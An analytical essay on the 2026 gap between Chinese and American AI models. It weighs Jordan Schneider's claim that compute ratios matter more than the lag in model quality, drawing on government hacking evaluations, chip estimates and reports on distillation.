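This probably explains the start-ups better than it explains DeepSeek. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that publishing earned it respect and attracted researchers. He also said DeepSeek sold access to its models at a small profit, so it could publish the weights and still find paying customers. Even for the start-ups, model quality may not be the whole reason. Schneider told the Council that selling software in China had always been very difficult, which would limit a Chinese lab's revenue however good its model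 was.

In January 2025 Schneider doubted that Chinese models would stay open. He told Brundage that no government would want strangers to be able to download a model that could "turn off the lights in a city", and he expected Beijing to restrict releases once models became that dangerous. By July 2026 Xi Jinping had publicly endorsed open models. Schneider noted that Xi had left himself room to change course, and that Chinese models still couldn't hack as well as Mythos, so the danger he had described in 2025 had not yet arisen.

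## 2026: a six-month gap and the argument that compute matters more

By Schneider's account to the Council on Foreign Relations, the gap shrank from 9–12 months in late May 2026 to 5–6 months in late July. Two strong Chinese models came out between those dates, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 16 June and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July. US government tests suggest that GLM-5.2 alone could account for most of the drop.

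In the same interview, he argued that the number of chips each side can use matters more than the size of the gap. His argument is persuasive about who will gain most from AI, but it doesn't explain how Chinese labs have kept up with so few chips.

### From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April and conceded in its technical paper that the model trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that V4 was not evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap. He put the American lead at about seven months and thought it might be growing, because American labs were using AI to develop their next models. His colleague Jessica Brandt also put the lead at seven months, though the Council itself takes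 no position.

CAISI, the US testing office, found that V4 Pro lagged by eight months, which may help explain Schneider's high figure for the spring. Without a stronger Chinese release, that lag would have grown to about nine months by late May, which is only the bottom of his range.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That six-month lag is in line with what Schneider said five weeks later.

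The difference in scores varied widely between tests. On one set of maths competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The maths problems were too easy to separate the models. PortBench is probably the better guide to how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because it is harder and because it is private, so developers can't train on it.

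Without Kimi K3, the lag would have grown to about seven months by the time of Schneider's interview. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 that month, but only on hacking, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for about 20 flaws.

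Schneider had the same reservation. In *Kimi and Xi*, ChinaTalk's emergency podcast about the release, he said "Kimi is still pre-Mythos", meaning that it could not easily hack systems that nobody had yet secured with Mythos's help.

A Chinese model can be only six months behind and still be far weaker than Mythos, because American models improved unusually fast that spring. UK AISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about as good at short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April, and their gains in hacking ability were among the largest the institute had ever measured.

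UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind on hacking overall, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that one of the institute's officials said on 4 June, before GLM-5.2 came out, that they might be only five to seven months behind. On hacking at least, the gap does not seem to have halved that summer as it did in Schneider's account.

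### Why he would rather count chips

Schneider argues that a lead in model quality is hard to keep because labs can easily copy or steal models, and that chips matter more for serving a model than for training it. For example, McGuire noted that DeepSeek had built V4 Pro but admitted it lacked the chips to offer it to most customers.

Most of the benefit of a model comes from running it, because companies earn money by running it for customers and the economy becomes more productive by using it. As Schneider said on ChinaTalk, "the point of AI is not to make labs money. It's to grow productivity." He concludes that over ten years or so, a country's gains will depend mostly on how much AI it can run, and therefore on its chips.

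Two countries could have equally good models while one has ten million AI chips and the other has one million. If developing the next model takes 300,000 chips, the first country uses 3% of its supply and the second uses 30%. The second country can keep up in model quality, but it has only 700,000 chips left for everything else, while the first has 9.7 million. If each chip can run ten AI agents, the first country can run 97 million agents and the second can run seven million. The first country's tenfold advantage in chips becomes an almost fourteenfold advantage in the number of agents it can run, even though a comparison of the two countries' models would show no gap.

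The first country would gain less than 14 times as much, though. Both would presumably put their agents on the most valuable work first, so each additional agent would add less than the one before.

Schneider gave Mallaby a similar example about hacking. If a future Kimi K4 were as good as Claude, he said, China's Ministry of State Security would still have ten or "probably" a hundred times fewer chips to hack with. His own ratio supports only the tenfold figure.

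Chips also matter less in hacking than in the wider economy. Mallaby pointed out that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Schneider replied that attackers now need a data centre with millions of dollars' worth of chips, which he hoped would eventually leave serious hacking to governments. That expense may keep out amateurs, but it is little obstacle to a rich criminal gang. Kimi K3 is a huge model, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026), but Schneider's colleague Aqib Zakaria, citing the investor Kevin Xu, said about a dozen chips costing a couple of million dollars could run it.

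### What the ratio counts

Schneider's compute ratio has stayed at ten to one or a little higher, but he has not always counted the same thing.

| Date | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10–15 to 1 | Advanced chips in the West and in China |
| July 2026, on ChinaTalk | 10 to 1 | Compute located outside and inside China |
| July 2026, to the Council | 10–12 to 1 | Chips and cloud computing available to the rest of the world and to China |
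| July 2026, forecast for the next five years | 10–13 to 1 | Chip output of TSMC, Samsung and Intel against that of Huawei and SMIC |

The wording of the December figure comes from the published description of *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race* and may not be Schneider's.

These ratios should differ more than they do. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, so the share of compute China can use should be larger than the share of chips it makes. He gave almost the same number for both, which suggests a rough estimate. His staff wrote in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk article, that "no one has high-confidence estimates" of how much AI compute China has. The change from 10–15 to 10–12 is therefore not evidence that China gained ground.

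The July ratios also compare China with the rest of the world, including Europe and India. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so if compute were spread evenly by population, the rest of the world would have about five times as much. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview with McGuire, Schneider asked whether they should count only the chips in the United States. McGuire said the country had well over half of the world's compute. If the overall ratio is ten to one, the United States alone has more than five times as much compute as China, with about a quarter of China's population.

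The same interview contains ChinaTalk's most detailed comparison of Chinese and American chips. McGuire multiplied the quality of each side's chips by the number it could make. He put Nvidia's best chip at about four times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's published plans included no chip better than its existing best until the end of 2027, and by then Nvidia expected to sell one 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. He assumed Nvidia would make seven to eight million chips in 2027, so Huawei would need about 200 million to match it.

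Schneider called this case "very compelling", but it doesn't fit his later forecast. On McGuire's figures, a tenfold American lead in 2025 would grow to 60- or 70-fold by 2027 unless Huawei made far more chips. Schneider expected the ratio to stay at ten to 13 for five years, which is much better for China. He may have been counting on a steep rise in Huawei's output, but he didn't say so.

### Why hadn't the gap grown?

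In the Kimi K3 episode, Zakaria objected that under the theory behind export controls, Chinese models should have been falling further behind because China had less compute, but they weren't. He asked Schneider whether Chinese labs were just using chips in Malaysia, or whether the theory was "cope".

Schneider answered that it was "a business model thing as much as it is a training run thing". Moonshot might be able to keep following American labs closely if it could distil their models, hire good researchers and find enough chips for training. But Anthropic was worth about a trillion dollars, many times more than Moonshot, partly because it had the compute to sell its models widely. Without income from such sales, he thought, Chinese labs would eventually struggle to compete unless the state or enthusiastic investors funded them.

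This explains well why the gap matters less than it seems to, but Zakaria had asked why it wasn't growing. Schneider more or less conceded that a tenfold disadvantage in compute had not yet made Chinese models fall further behind.

His prediction that money will run short is also less certain than it sounds, because both of his exceptions already applied. Later in the episode, Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, reported that DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from investors including Tencent and state funds. Investors were also willing to wait on Z.ai, which CAISI valued at $65 billion in July 2026 even though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

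Distillation and foreign chips are a more direct answer to Zakaria's question. The White House and the leading American labs have accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and Anthropic alleges more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. McGuire reported that US officials believed DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did not disclose in its paper which chips it had used. If these accusations are true, Chinese labs have kept up partly by using American compute, and the gap is weak evidence of what they could do without it.

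Distillation may not transfer every skill equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible because American labs block many hacking requests in their public models, so a model trained on their outputs has fewer hacking examples to learn from.

### Chinese models on American chips

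Mallaby raised a different problem. If a Chinese open-weight model running on American chips is good and cheap enough, it takes revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. He saw open models as China's "counterweapon" to export controls.

Schneider agreed this was a serious long-term threat to the American labs. But he said hardly anyone was paying for Chinese models yet, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would set their prices to keep it that way.

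That may be difficult. Mallaby himself said that Kimi K3 was cheap per token (the unit of text that AI companies charge for) but not per completed task. Some other Chinese models, however, are cheap by both measures. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could reliably solve. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was far larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 28 cents. A company that doesn't need the best model could save a lot.

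Schneider gave a better answer on ChinaTalk, where he imagined that free Chinese models were nearly as good as American ones and nobody could make much money from developing models. He said progress would probably slow down, but the rest of the world would still have ten times China's compute and ten times as many agents at work. It would also stop paying the labs what he called a "tax".

This argument works if the question is which economies gain most. A Chinese model running in Texas makes American companies more productive. But the ratio depends partly on AI being profitable. In the 2025 hardware interview, Schneider said that Huawei was competing with "the flagship of global capitalism", because so much of the world's investment was going into Nvidia's chips. If free models made AI much less profitable, some of that investment could disappear. Cloud companies could still earn money by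 running the free models, so the ratio would probably shrink but not collapse.

### Chips and distillation in late 2026

Later reports support the idea that American technology had helped Chinese labs keep up. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026) that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to this computing power. Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would return the gap to the lower end of Schneider's estimate for the spring.

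The importance of distillation is still disputed. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an American official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. That ratio of about 14 to one is close to Schneider's, but it compares only two sites, and China could have more of its compute spread over smaller ones.

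DeepSeek's progress with Huawei's chips is evidence to the contrary. In TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In April it had been unable to serve V4 Pro to most customers. Chinese chips can evidently do the work of serving users, which Schneider considers most important, but this doesn't show that Huawei can make enough of them.

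### Waiting for a Chinese Mythos

In July 2026 the unsigned introduction to a podcast episode, also called *China's Mythos Moment*, described a Chinese Mythos-level model as "inevitable and only months off". It cited Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, who had told Elon Musk that China would have one before the end of the year, and the American think tank IAPS, which expected one in February 2027.

Schneider did not give a date of his own, but in the ChinaTalk article he estimated how Beijing would respond. He put a 65% chance on a staged release like Anthropic's release of Mythos, in which government bodies and trusted companies get the model first and have time to fix their systems. He gave a 20% chance to an ordinary release with little interference and a 15% chance to the state taking control of the model.

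No Chinese model is known to have matched Mythos by early December 2026, when Mythos was eight months old, though Tang's deadline had not yet passed. China's lag behind the best American model in hacking was therefore already longer than the five or six months Schneider gave in his July interview, and it will be about ten months if IAPS is right. Schneider is not known to have updated his estimate since that interview.
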